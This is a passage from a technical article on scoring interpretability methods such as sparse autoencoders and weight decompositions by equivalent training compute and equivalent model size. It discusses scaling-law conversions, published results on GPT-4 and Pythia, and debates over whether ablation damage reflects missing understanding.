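Measurement errors also matter more at this scale. Halving the compute of the 344-million-parameter model would raise its loss by 0.14 nats. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, halving the compute from 10^24 operations raises the loss by only 0.019 nats. Small differences in data or training settings between the models in a family could easily change the loss by that much, which would look like a doubling or halving of compute.

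### The cost of a model family

Conmy objected that the measure takes a lot of compute, because it depends on facts about smaller language models as well as on the SAE. He expected the measure to be useful alongside loss recovered, but not to replace it. Gao replied that the smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model series already include them.

The compute required supports Gao's reply for a developer that trains its own models. If each model in a family uses a tenth of the compute of the next, the smaller ones together add only about 11% to the compute used by the largest. The share is larger when the models are spaced more closely. In the fit by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the five smaller models together took about a third as much compute as the sixth. OpenAI already had a suitable family for GPT-4, since Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders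 on a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup.

The calculation is harder for outside researchers. They can use a published series such as Pythia, but many open models have no smaller versions trained in the same way. They also can't convert another paper's result if it gives only the percentage of loss recovered, because they need the original loss and the baseline to work out the substituted loss. Bushnaq found that many papers don't report these numbers or make them hard to find.

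Conmy also worried that the measure would not allow comparisons between parts of a model, since replacing some parts does much more harm than replacing others. Gao answered that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because some parts carry more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that one could rescale equivalent compute into a "compute efficiency recovered". This rescaling would again require an ablation baseline.

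### Differences in data and tokenizers

A borrowed scaling curve may come from models trained on different text or with a different tokenizer. The floor in the fit by Chudnovsky and colleagues is more than half a nat higher than the one in the refitted Chinchilla curve, and part of that gap may reflect these differences. Measuring the loss in bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer but not for the data. If the original model was trained on a different mix of text from the models used to fit the curve, its loss may be unusually high or low for its compute.

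Some of this error cancels in the formula with two losses. If the original model's training recipe were twice as efficient as the family's at every scale, the curve would overstate the compute needed to reach both the original loss and the substituted loss by a factor of two, leaving the ratio unchanged. A difference in the floor or the exponent does not cancel. A mismatch between the evaluation text and the original model's training data does not cancel either, and it can make some substitutions lower the loss, as happened with Gemma-7B. The equivalent compute is then above 100%, but this does not show that the substitution improved the model in general.

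### Compute-equivalent gain in studies of algorithmic progress

Researchers who study progress in AI use the same conversion to compare training methods. If a new method reaches a given loss with a fifth of the compute that an old one needs, its compute-equivalent gain is five. Chudnovsky and colleagues borrow this term and define compute-equivalent loss as one minus the gain. When the compute spent matches the curve, compute-equivalent loss equals the compute shortfall.

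Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that such gains can depend heavily on scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats above it. The gain grows because the two types of network have different exponents, so no single number describes how much more efficient transformers are.

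A substitution that raised a model's loss from 2.5 to 3.4 nats above the floor would therefore have an equivalent compute almost four times smaller on the LSTM curve than on the transformer curve. Differences among transformers seem to matter much less. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made since 2017, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding position, the exponent stayed nearly the same. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so this is only weak evidence that a curve from an older transformer family can be used for a much larger modern model.

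## Equivalent model size and how it differs from equivalent compute

A researcher can also convert the substituted model's loss into an equivalent size, which is the parameter count of an ordinary model with the same loss divided by the original model's parameter count. If a 70-billion-parameter model with an SAE inserted predicts text as well as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, its equivalent size is 10%.

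The definition must also specify how many tokens the smaller model is trained on, because its loss depends on training data as well as size. Bushnaq's version uses as many tokens as the original model had, which gives the fixed-token size. The alternative uses the best number of tokens for the smaller model's size, about 20 per parameter, which gives the compute-optimal size. The two sizes can differ by more than a factor of two for the same substitution.

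### Solving the loss curve for size

The curve that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss floor. The size term, A / N^α, is the loss that a larger model would remove, and the data term, B / D^β, is the loss that more training tokens would remove. With the number of tokens D held fixed, solving for N gives

N = (A / (L − E − B / D^β))^(1/α)

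Applying this to the substituted model and the original, then dividing, removes A:

fixed-token size = ((L_orig − E − B / D^β) / (L_sub − E − B / D^β))^(1/α)

Under compute-optimal training, the size and data terms shrink together in a constant proportion. The whole distance to the floor can then stand in for the size term:

compute-optimal size = ((L_orig − E) / (L_sub − E))^(1/α)

This is the formula for equivalent compute with the exponent α in place of γ.

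Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, is a convenient example because it is close to compute-optimal. The refitted constants give it a size term of 0.081 nats, a data term of 0.075 and a loss of 1.974. Suppose a decomposition raises the loss by 0.1 nats. If the number of training tokens is held fixed, the whole rise goes into the size term, which grows from 0.081 to 0.181, and the equivalent model has 7 billion parameters, or 10% of Chinchilla's. If model size and training tokens are instead scaled together compute-optimally, the loss above the floor rises from 0.157 to 0.257 nats, and the equivalent model has about 17 billion parameters, or 24% of Chinchilla's, trained on 350 billion tokens.

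| Rise in loss (nats) | Fixed-token size | Compute-optimal size | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72% | 84% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 24% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

For a small rise in loss, the fixed-token size nearly equals the equivalent compute, because at the compute-optimal point a small cut in compute raises the loss by the same amount whether it comes from a smaller model or from less data. For larger rises, the fixed-token size is higher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has far more data than suits its size, so training it takes about 60% more compute than training the 17-billion-parameter model with the same loss.

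The fixed-token version is easier to measure on a family such as Pythia, whose models share their training data. For example, a loss increase of 0.22 nats brings the 6.9-billion-parameter model to the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the fixed-token size is 20%, and no curve has to be fitted.

Researchers who compress models use the same construction. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats storing weights at low precision as a reduction in the effective number of parameters, and changes only the size term of the loss curve. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) describes an earlier law with an "effective parameter multiplier", fitted separately for each type of compression.

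### The square-root relation

With 20 training tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², of compute. Because compute grows as the square of model size, a tenth of the compute corresponds to about 32% of the parameters, and half the parameters correspond to a quarter of the compute.

The exponent depends on the fit. In the original Chinchilla fit, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.454, so with 10% of the compute, the best model has 35% as many parameters. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has an exponent of 0.513, which gives 31%. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits part of the Chinchilla data and gets 0.567, which gives 27%. The rule of about a third is therefore accurate enough for a rough conversion.

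OpenAI reported that the loss with its largest GPT-4 autoencoder was equivalent to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same loss corresponds to a compute-optimal model about a third of GPT-4's size. If GPT-4 was close to compute-optimal and the refitted exponents apply to it, the fixed-token size is about 14% of GPT-4's. A reader who hears "a third of the size" will probably think the autoencoder preserves much more than a reader who hears "a tenth of the compute", although both describe the same measurement. Reports of equivalent size need to specify whether it is compute-optimal or fixed-token, and neither version measures how many of the original model's skills remain.

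### Earlier uses of equivalent size

In *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic measured the performance lost by making models more interpretable as an equivalent reduction in model size. They changed the activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron in an MLP responds to its input, so that strong inputs suppress weak ones. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. This discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons. In preliminary experiments, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, with a greater loss for larger models.

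Adding a normalization layer, which rescales the activations, removed almost all of this penalty. Models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, a difference of about 0.01 nats either way. In models of up to 40 layers, human evaluators could quickly find an explanation for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%.

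Elhage and colleagues suspect that the extra layer partly defeats the purpose of the new activation function. The layer can amplify weak activations that the function had suppressed, which lets the model keep using concepts spread across many neurons. If so, some of the recovered performance comes from computation that is still hard to interpret.

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) used effective size to measure damage from repeated training data. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the measure is a fixed-token size. In one experiment, a tenth of the training tokens came from a small set of text repeated about 100 times. An 800-million-parameter model trained this way had a loss nearly as high as that of a normal 340-million-parameter model.

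The effective size also depended on the test. When repeated text made up 3% of the training data, the most harmful number of repetitions made models perform on ordinary text like models at most 1.15 times smaller. On a copying test, the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, the same training made several models perform like models three times smaller. The repetition had also weakened the attention pattern that induction heads use for copying. Equivalent compute wouldn't show this damage either, because it is also calculated from the average loss.

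### Comparing effective sizes across models

Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that effective parameter count is hard to compare across model sizes and training lengths, so their own study of repeated data uses a compute measure instead. They object that the earlier study gave every model the same number of tokens, which left the larger models undertrained and the smaller ones heavily overtrained.

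The detail about larger models looks wrong. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 billion tokens is compute-optimal for a model with 5 billion parameters, so even the 800-million-parameter model was trained on about six times its compute-optimal amount. But the amount of overtraining did vary widely, from 125 tokens per parameter for that model to about 67,000 for one with 1.5 million parameters.

The same fixed-token size can correspond to different amounts of compute. Suppose two models are each trained on 100 billion tokens, and a substitution halves the fixed-token size of both. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the equivalent compute is 39% for a model with 800 million parameters and 55% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model has plenty of data, so most of its loss above the floor comes from its size, and halving that size raises the loss more. The larger model is short of data, and halving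 its size doesn't change the loss this causes.

The criticism has less force against the compute-optimal size, which is the equivalent compute raised to a power of about one half and so ranks substitutions in the same order. The only difference is that the losses look smaller. In the study by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the largest model lost the equivalent of 33% of its compute under the worst repetition, which converts to a model about 18% smaller.

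### Comparison with a named model

Most readers would find it easier to understand that a substituted model "performs like the previous generation". Greenblatt made this kind of comparison in roughly estimating when an explanation would bring GPT-4 down to the level of GPT-3.5. But successive generations differ in data and training methods as well as in size and compute. Hernandez and colleagues note that GPT-2 had ten times the parameters and ten times the data of its predecessor. Developers of later models also chose which sources to include, how to filter them and how to remove duplicates. At the time, little public research had measured the effects of these choices.

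Comparing a substituted model to a named model can mislead, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. Gopher was larger than Chinchilla but trained on less data. On the refitted curve, a rise of about 0.02 nats would bring Chinchilla to the loss of a model trained like Gopher. One could then say the substituted Chinchilla performs like a model four times its size, or like one with the same training compute. Its equivalent compute would be only about half of Chinchilla's actual training compute, because the scaling curve compares it with models that divide their compute well between size and data.

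*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing every model with a single reference family. It defines a model's effective size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well on downstream tasks. Dividing effective size by actual size gives the model's "density", which rises when developers use better data or methods. One could apply the same calculation to a substituted model, using its benchmark scores instead of its loss. But sudden jumps in ability make it hard to predict benchmark performance from small reference models.

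### The cost of training interpretable models

Some researchers build models meant to be interpretable from the start and report how much more compute these models need to match an ordinary model. This training overhead uses the same unit as equivalent compute, but an equivalent compute of 10% means that replacing part of an existing model with its explanation made its predictions much worse, whereas a tenfold overhead means that a developer used ten times as much compute to train a different model. That model predicts as well as an ordinary one, and its more interpretable parts produce the predictions.

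The largest overhead comes from restricting every weight. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, so researchers can trace a behaviour through a small part of the network. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

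These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units designed for dense blocks of numbers, and these units handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the dense units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Many neurons also stop responding during training. Better software could reduce the overhead, but Gao and colleagues do not expect these models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe the compute required as substantial.

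Restricting activations adds less overhead. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a sparse bottleneck before every MLP, so that each MLP receives only a combination of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary. The estimated overhead is 8 to 14 times for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. That model needed 20 billion training tokens to reach a loss of 2.81 nats, while an ordinary model reached 2.83 nats with 3 billion tokens. The ordinary model was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal amount. A smaller ordinary model trained on more data might have reached that loss with less compute, so the overhead compared with the best ordinary training could be higher.

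An overhead can also be extra size. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. An ordinary model with an eighth as many neurons had the same loss. To test whether the neurons were interpretable, they had a language model describe each one and use the description to predict which text would activate it. The predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% for the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. A sparse model like this uses very few of its neurons on any one token, so its parameter count is a poor guide to the compute needed to run it.

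The smallest reported overhead comes from a module near the model's output, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by Guide Labs in August 2026. The module rewrites the model's final internal state as a sum of labelled concepts, learned concepts without labels and a remainder. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. The researchers trained models with and without the module across three orders of magnitude of compute, and conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty.

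The evidence for a small overhead at 8 billion parameters is indirect, because Madsen and colleagues report differences in the fitted exponents rather than a compute multiplier. For ordinary next-token models, adding the module changed the exponent for loss from −0.060 to −0.070, so loss fell faster with compute. They attribute this mainly to the smallest models, where the module takes up most of the parameters. The fitted loss floor also fell from 1.86 to 1.19 nats, but the uncertainty range for the lower figure is about 0.5 to 1.6.

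Steerling-8B had no counterpart of the same size without the module. Its loss was 2.72 nats, while the fit to smaller models had predicted 2.61. Even on the steepest power law in the study, an error of 0.11 nats corresponds to more than 40% of the compute, so the prediction is too imprecise to rule out a substantial overhead. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the module's overhead. Even if the overhead were low, the model would be only partly interpretable. The module shows which concepts contribute to the output, but the transformer layers that compute those concepts remain as hard to interpret as in other models.

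## What published decompositions score on the compute scale

Only three studies seem to have converted a decomposition's loss into a share of the original model's training compute. Most of their scores fall between 8% and 27%, even where the percentage of loss recovered is above 95%.

### A sparse autoencoder in GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4, which raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They had trained the SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its directions had stopped responding to text. They reported the 10% figure in the main text and added in a footnote that the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation.

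OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), lists the result among the work's limitations and describes it as performance equivalent to a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". OpenAI says that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of directions.

The paper gives the SAE's size, its position in the network and the length of the text samples (64 tokens), but not GPT-4's loss, the loss with the SAE inserted, or the method for converting loss to compute. Gao and colleagues had a family of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture, so they could have fitted a scaling curve. Or they could have found the point in GPT-4's own training run with the same loss, which can give a different answer.

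The two scores are hard to reconcile using a scaling curve fitted to other models. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the residual stream raised the loss by 10 to 28 nats, depending on the layer. If it raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats, the unrecovered 1.8% would be 0.18 nats. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but if it was 10^25 operations, cutting it to a tenth would raise the loss by only 0.05 nats on the refitted Chinchilla curve. A rise of 0.18 nats would be equivalent to training with about 0.3% of the compute.

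GPT-4's loss may have fallen faster with compute on this text than the Chinchilla curve implies. Using the loss curve from GPT-4's own training run would also bring the numbers closer together, because the high learning rate keeps the loss up until late in a run. Without the two losses, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 10% depends on the method.

### A weight decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model

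Bushnaq and colleagues published a fuller set of scores in 2026. Their original model was trained on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile. They decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, and left the embedding unchanged. The embedding holds the remaining parameters, and it turns tokens into vectors and the final vectors back into predictions.

The network that estimates how necessary each piece is gives it an importance between 0 (the piece can be switched off) and 1 (it has to stay fully on). The researchers then ran the model with the pieces set to different strengths:

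- **All on.** Every piece runs at full strength. The pieces do not add up exactly to the original weights, and this mode leaves out only the small remainder. The other modes leave it out too.
- **Random.** Each piece runs at a random strength between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 0 therefore runs at half strength on average, while one with importance 1 is unaffected.
- **Threshold.** Pieces with an importance above a chosen value run at full strength, and the others are off.
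- **Importance as strength.** A piece with an importance of 0.3 runs at 30% of its full strength.

Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure "pretraining compute recovered" and read it from the original model's training curve. A score of 26.9% means that the original model had the same loss as the decomposed model 26.9% of the way through training. The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the loss recovered with a uniform guess as the baseline. A uniform guess over this model's vocabulary of 50,277 tokens has a loss of 10.83 nats.

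| Mode | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered | Loss recovered from a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All on | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Threshold 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 97.0% |
| Importance as strength | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.5% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The compute score and the loss recovered are calculated from the same losses, so they rank the modes in the same order. But from the second row to the last, the compute score falls by a factor of ten while the loss recovered drops by less than four percentage points. This happens because the original model had covered 96.2% of the distance from a uniform guess to its final loss after 8% of its training, and the last 73% of the run lowered the loss by 0.13 nats. A substitute can therefore recover 96% of the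 loss and predict no better than the original did after about a twelfth of its training.

This difference may not be obvious from the text the model writes. Bushnaq and colleagues compared samples from several modes and found them similar to the original model's in most cases. They did not test separate abilities in each mode, so the table cannot show what the model had learned from the lost compute.

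The score of 82.4% is weak evidence that the decomposition works, because this mode switches nothing off. It mainly shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights, and any accurate way of splitting the matrices would score well. The threshold modes are closer to the purpose of a decomposition, which is to account for each prediction with a few pieces. With a threshold of 0, only about 2% of the pieces in use are on at an average position. Raising the threshold to 0.1 adds only another 0.01 nats to the loss, so the pieces with very low importance contribute little.

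Training the decomposition on the threshold or importance modes would easily inflate even these scores, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not do it. They warn that it would make almost perfect reconstruction trivial without capturing more of the model's computation. The pieces could learn to produce the right output in one exact combination, whatever the original weights do.

The table also omits their hardest test, in which a search sets the strengths of the unimportant pieces to do as much damage as possible. They report the result as a KL divergence, which measures how far the substituted model's predictions move from the original's. The divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The worst combinations destroy the model's predictions, even though the search changes only pieces that the decomposition marks as at least partly unnecessary.

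### Comparing the two results

Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method compares favourably with the GPT-4 sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their method recovers between 8% and 27% of the compute while decomposing the whole model, whereas the SAE recovered 10% while replacing the activations at only one layer. This wider coverage counts in favour of the weight decomposition, because inserting SAEs at several layers of GPT-4 would probably have lowered the SAE score further.

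The upper end of their range comes from the random mode, which has no counterpart in the SAE test. The threshold modes are the closest match, because the directions an SAE doesn't select contribute nothing when it rebuilds an activation. These modes score 8% to 12%, about the same as the SAE. This comparison favours the SAE in one respect, since it was trained with the same rule for switching directions off that the test used.

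The models also differ greatly in scale. The small model took about 2 × 10^19 operations to train, and a 0.13-nat rise in loss left it with 26.9% of that compute. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the same rise would leave a model trained with 10^25 operations with less than 1%. Similar scores on the two models therefore do not mean that the decompositions raised the loss by similar amounts, and a decomposition of GPT-4 would have to raise the loss by far less than 0.13 nats to score 27%.

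In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both models were about equally close to compute-optimal training. Theirs was far from it, with roughly 780 training tokens per parameter instead of 20. A training curve that long is nearly flat at the end, which lowers the score for any given rise in loss. The loss formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an idea of the effect. The last two columns apply it to a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens:

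| Rise in loss (nats) | Reported score | Formula, training curve | Formula, scaling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82.4% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.13 | 26.9% | 32% | 55% |
| 0.31 | 8.0% | 11% | 27% |

The constants come from different training data, and the formula ignores the learning rate, which raises the reported scores somewhat. The formula's training curve is still fairly close to the reported scores. The scaling curve gives about two to three times as much for the larger rises. If OpenAI used a scaling curve for GPT-4, the same method might have given the small model 27% to 55% instead of 8% to 27%.

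These differences affect the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their size for GPT-4, so it is unclear from the published scores which method captures more of a model. The scores do show that each substituted model predicts much worse than its percentage of loss recovered would suggest.

### Measurements on Pythia-160M

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also reports this measure, but describes it differently. Bushnaq and colleagues, writing later, knew of no work besides the GPT-4 study that reports it. Paulo and Belrose compared a substituted Pythia-160M with checkpoints that the model's developers had saved during training. They report the share of the training data that the matching checkpoint had seen, which for a model of fixed size is also its share of the compute.

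Replacing the MLP in the sixth layer with a transcoder gave the model about the same loss as a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. This one had 32,768 units, with 32 active at a time, plus a linear path from input to output. An SAE on the residual stream of the same layer gave a loss close to that of a checkpoint trained on 10% of the data.

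Paulo and Belrose then tested explanations written in words. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of when each transcoder unit is active. A second model, Llama 3 8B, used the description to predict how active the unit would be at the last token of a passage. The researchers rescaled these predictions to match the usual distribution of activity, kept the 32 largest and ran the rest of Pythia on those. Testing every unit on 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions.

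With all the units simulated in this way, the model's loss matched that of a checkpoint 10% to 15% of the way through training, which is about the same loss as when the MLP's output is set to zero. On this measure, the descriptions preserved almost nothing of what the MLP contributes. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

The main problem was that the descriptions were too broad. On average, the predictor correctly identified inactive units about 80% of the time. With 32,768 units, the other 20% would mean about 6,500 units wrongly predicted to be active per token, when only 32 actually are. Even 99% accuracy on inactive units would leave about ten times too many units on.

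These scores are rough because the sample of 10,000 passages was small. The original model's loss on it was 3.19 ± 0.09 nats, and the loss did not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next. Paulo and Belrose say this prevents a more precise estimate. The gap between 25% and 10% is probably real, but a difference of a few percentage points would mean little.

### How often researchers use the scale

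Before working on the 67-million-parameter model, Lucius Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs would keep between 0.01 and 0.1 of the original model's performance, or less, measured by equivalent compute. He said he would be surprised if any SAE had reached 0.5 on a model with much performance to lose. He extrapolated from Chinchilla scaling curves rather than surveying published results, because he could not convert the results in most papers to equivalent compute.

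The residual-stream SAE in Pythia-160M scores about 10%, which is at the top of Bushnaq's range and far below the 50% that would have surprised him. But Paulo and Belrose compared Pythia-160M with its own checkpoints, whereas Bushnaq had compute-optimal training in mind.

Other papers have mostly quoted the GPT-4 result or used the older measures. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the 10% figure to show how much damage SAEs do and to justify adjusting the model to work with an inserted SAE. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) follows SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, and reports the raw loss increase and the percentage of loss recovered relative to zero ablation. Its experiments include Pythia-160M, whose public checkpoints could be used to convert the loss increase to lost training compute.

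Researchers have also applied weight decomposition to larger models, but so far only to one matrix at a time. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on single matrices from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To check whether the pieces had a recognisable meaning, they gave a language model four passages that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the Gemma matrix, the language model was right 20% of the time with pieces from the existing method, no better than guessing. It was right 62% of the time with pieces from Cao and colleagues' new method, which ties each piece to a direction in the activations. The existing method may therefore need changes before it works on larger models, and the scores for the 67-million-parameter model are a poor guide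 to how a decomposition of a whole multi-billion-parameter model would score.

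## Whether the shortfall shows missing understanding or damage from the substitution

A low equivalent compute may mean that an explanation leaves out much of what the network computes, or that the substitution itself damaged the network. The first reading assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues state, that if a substituted model fails to reproduce the original's behaviour, the decomposition has missed important mechanisms or included false ones. But a substitution may give later layers activations unlike any they received in training. A small error in the explanation could then do a lot of damage, and the equivalent compute would understate how much of the network the explanation captures.

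### The dispute over clumsy ablations

In the 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Neel Nanda said he was unsure whether the lost performance comes from a different algorithm that the explanation had missed or from "some clumsiness in our ablations". He argued that any ablation pushes a model somewhat outside its usual states. Mean ablation changes the overall size of the activations, which affects the normalization layers, and resample ablation can bring in odd information. One attention head may also partly cancel another, so replacing only one leaves the other's output uncorrected.

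A Redwood researcher replied that he saw no reason to blame anything but the explanation, which was probably wrong in some important way. Logic partly supports him. A perfect explanation of a component would predict its output exactly, and substituting the prediction would change nothing, so any damage from an SAE or a hand-written rule must start with an error in the explanation. Nanda's point still matters, because the loss may rise out of proportion to that error. His argument is stronger for circuit hypotheses, where researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit. A hypothesis can include every part that carries information about the text and still score badly if zero ablation also removes a constant that later layers rely on.

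Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much of the damage from ablation comes from the substituted values. They distinguish deletion, which removes information about the text, from spoofing, which inserts false or inconsistent information. Their method searches for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. Any constant deletes all the information the output carried about the text, so if another ablation method does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing.

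The test used GPT-2 small and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Spoofing therefore caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

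These results support Nanda's claim about ablation, at least on this task. They also give another reason to distrust high percentages of loss recovered. If the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, a substitute that recovered 98% of the loss measured against zero ablation would recover only 82% measured against the best constant. But an SAE's reconstruction changes with the text, and it may cause much less spoofing than a constant.

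### SAE errors compared with random errors

Wes Gurnee tested SAE reconstructions on GPT-2 small in 2024. He replaced each residual stream activation with its SAE reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. If SAE errors were like random noise, the two replacements would do equal damage. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions did more damage in every layer. Compared with the random points, they caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence from the model's original predictions and raised the loss about 2 to 4 times as much.

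Gurnee ruled out two simple causes of the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to have too small a norm, but shrinking the original activation to the same norm barely changed the predictions. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so it didn't come from errors building up over a passage. The gap was smaller for SAEs on attention outputs, where the divergence was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of random errors.

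The experiment shows that SAE errors lie in directions that affect the model's output more than random directions do. An SAE could make such errors by leaving out something the later layers use or by adding something false. Random errors may also be unusually harmless, as Gurnee suggested. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but only 500 affect the output. On average, half of a random error's squared length falls in those 500. Divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, so an SAE error confined to those 500 dimensions would do twice as much damage as a random error of the same length. A ratio of 4.5 would arise if only 22% of the dimensions affected the output.

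Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic random errors. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, took the difference between two of them, and moved the original activation in that direction by the length of the SAE's error. This generally did about as much damage as the SAE's error, although the match varied between layers. Most of Gurnee's ratio therefore seems to arise because the random directions he used do little damage. The result does not settle the dispute, because leaving out a real feature also produces an error in a direction along which activations normally vary.

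Another experiment suggests that GPT-2 does not process SAE reconstructions as strange inputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes gradually moving one real activation towards another and recording where the model's output changes most sharply. Moving towards the SAE's reconstruction of the target gave almost the same result, but the sharp change came slightly later, which suggests a small loss of information.

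Part of the SAE error also looks like omission. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. A direction missing from the dictionary could produce such an error, because the activation still contains the missing content in a simple form. The study proposes that the rest may include "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not remove these errors quickly.

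### Fine-tuning around the substitution

The participants in the dialogue also discussed making the substitution less clumsy by retraining the rest of the model around the explanation or learning a linear function on top of it. If a little training restored most of the lost performance, the damage might have been superficial.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) tried the first approach. They kept the SAE fixed and added a small trainable correction to each of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few adjustable numbers. A rank-16 correction to a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix has 1.4% as many as the matrix itself. After training on 15 million tokens, the corrections had closed between 30% and 55% of the loss gap, and the loss was still falling. Correcting only the layer directly after the SAE gave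 88% of the improvement. But the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

This repair would make a large difference on the compute scale. With OpenAI's SAE inserted, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of its compute. If a similar correction closed 30% to 55% of the resulting gap in loss, then by the exponent from the refitted Chinchilla curve, that figure would rise to between 18% and 32%.

But it is unclear what the correction repairs. Pretraining fitted the next layer to activations of a certain scale and distribution, and the correction may only adjust that layer to slightly different ones. A large share of the improvement comes from a single layer, which fits this explanation. The correction could also relearn something the SAE left out. Suppose the SAE drops a direction that represents legal text but keeps directions for "plaintiff" and "statute". A later layer could learn to infer the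 missing information from those two. The loss would fall even though the explanation had not improved. In both cases, the new score describes an altered model rather than the one the researchers wanted to explain.

Changing the SAE avoids this last problem. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs to reconstruct activations as usual, but for the last 25 million tokens also trained them to preserve the model's predictions. This closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Correcting the model's weights or adding a small module after the SAE also helped, but combining the methods gave little further improvement. Limiting the change in the SAE's weights to rank 2 still gave more than half the benefit.

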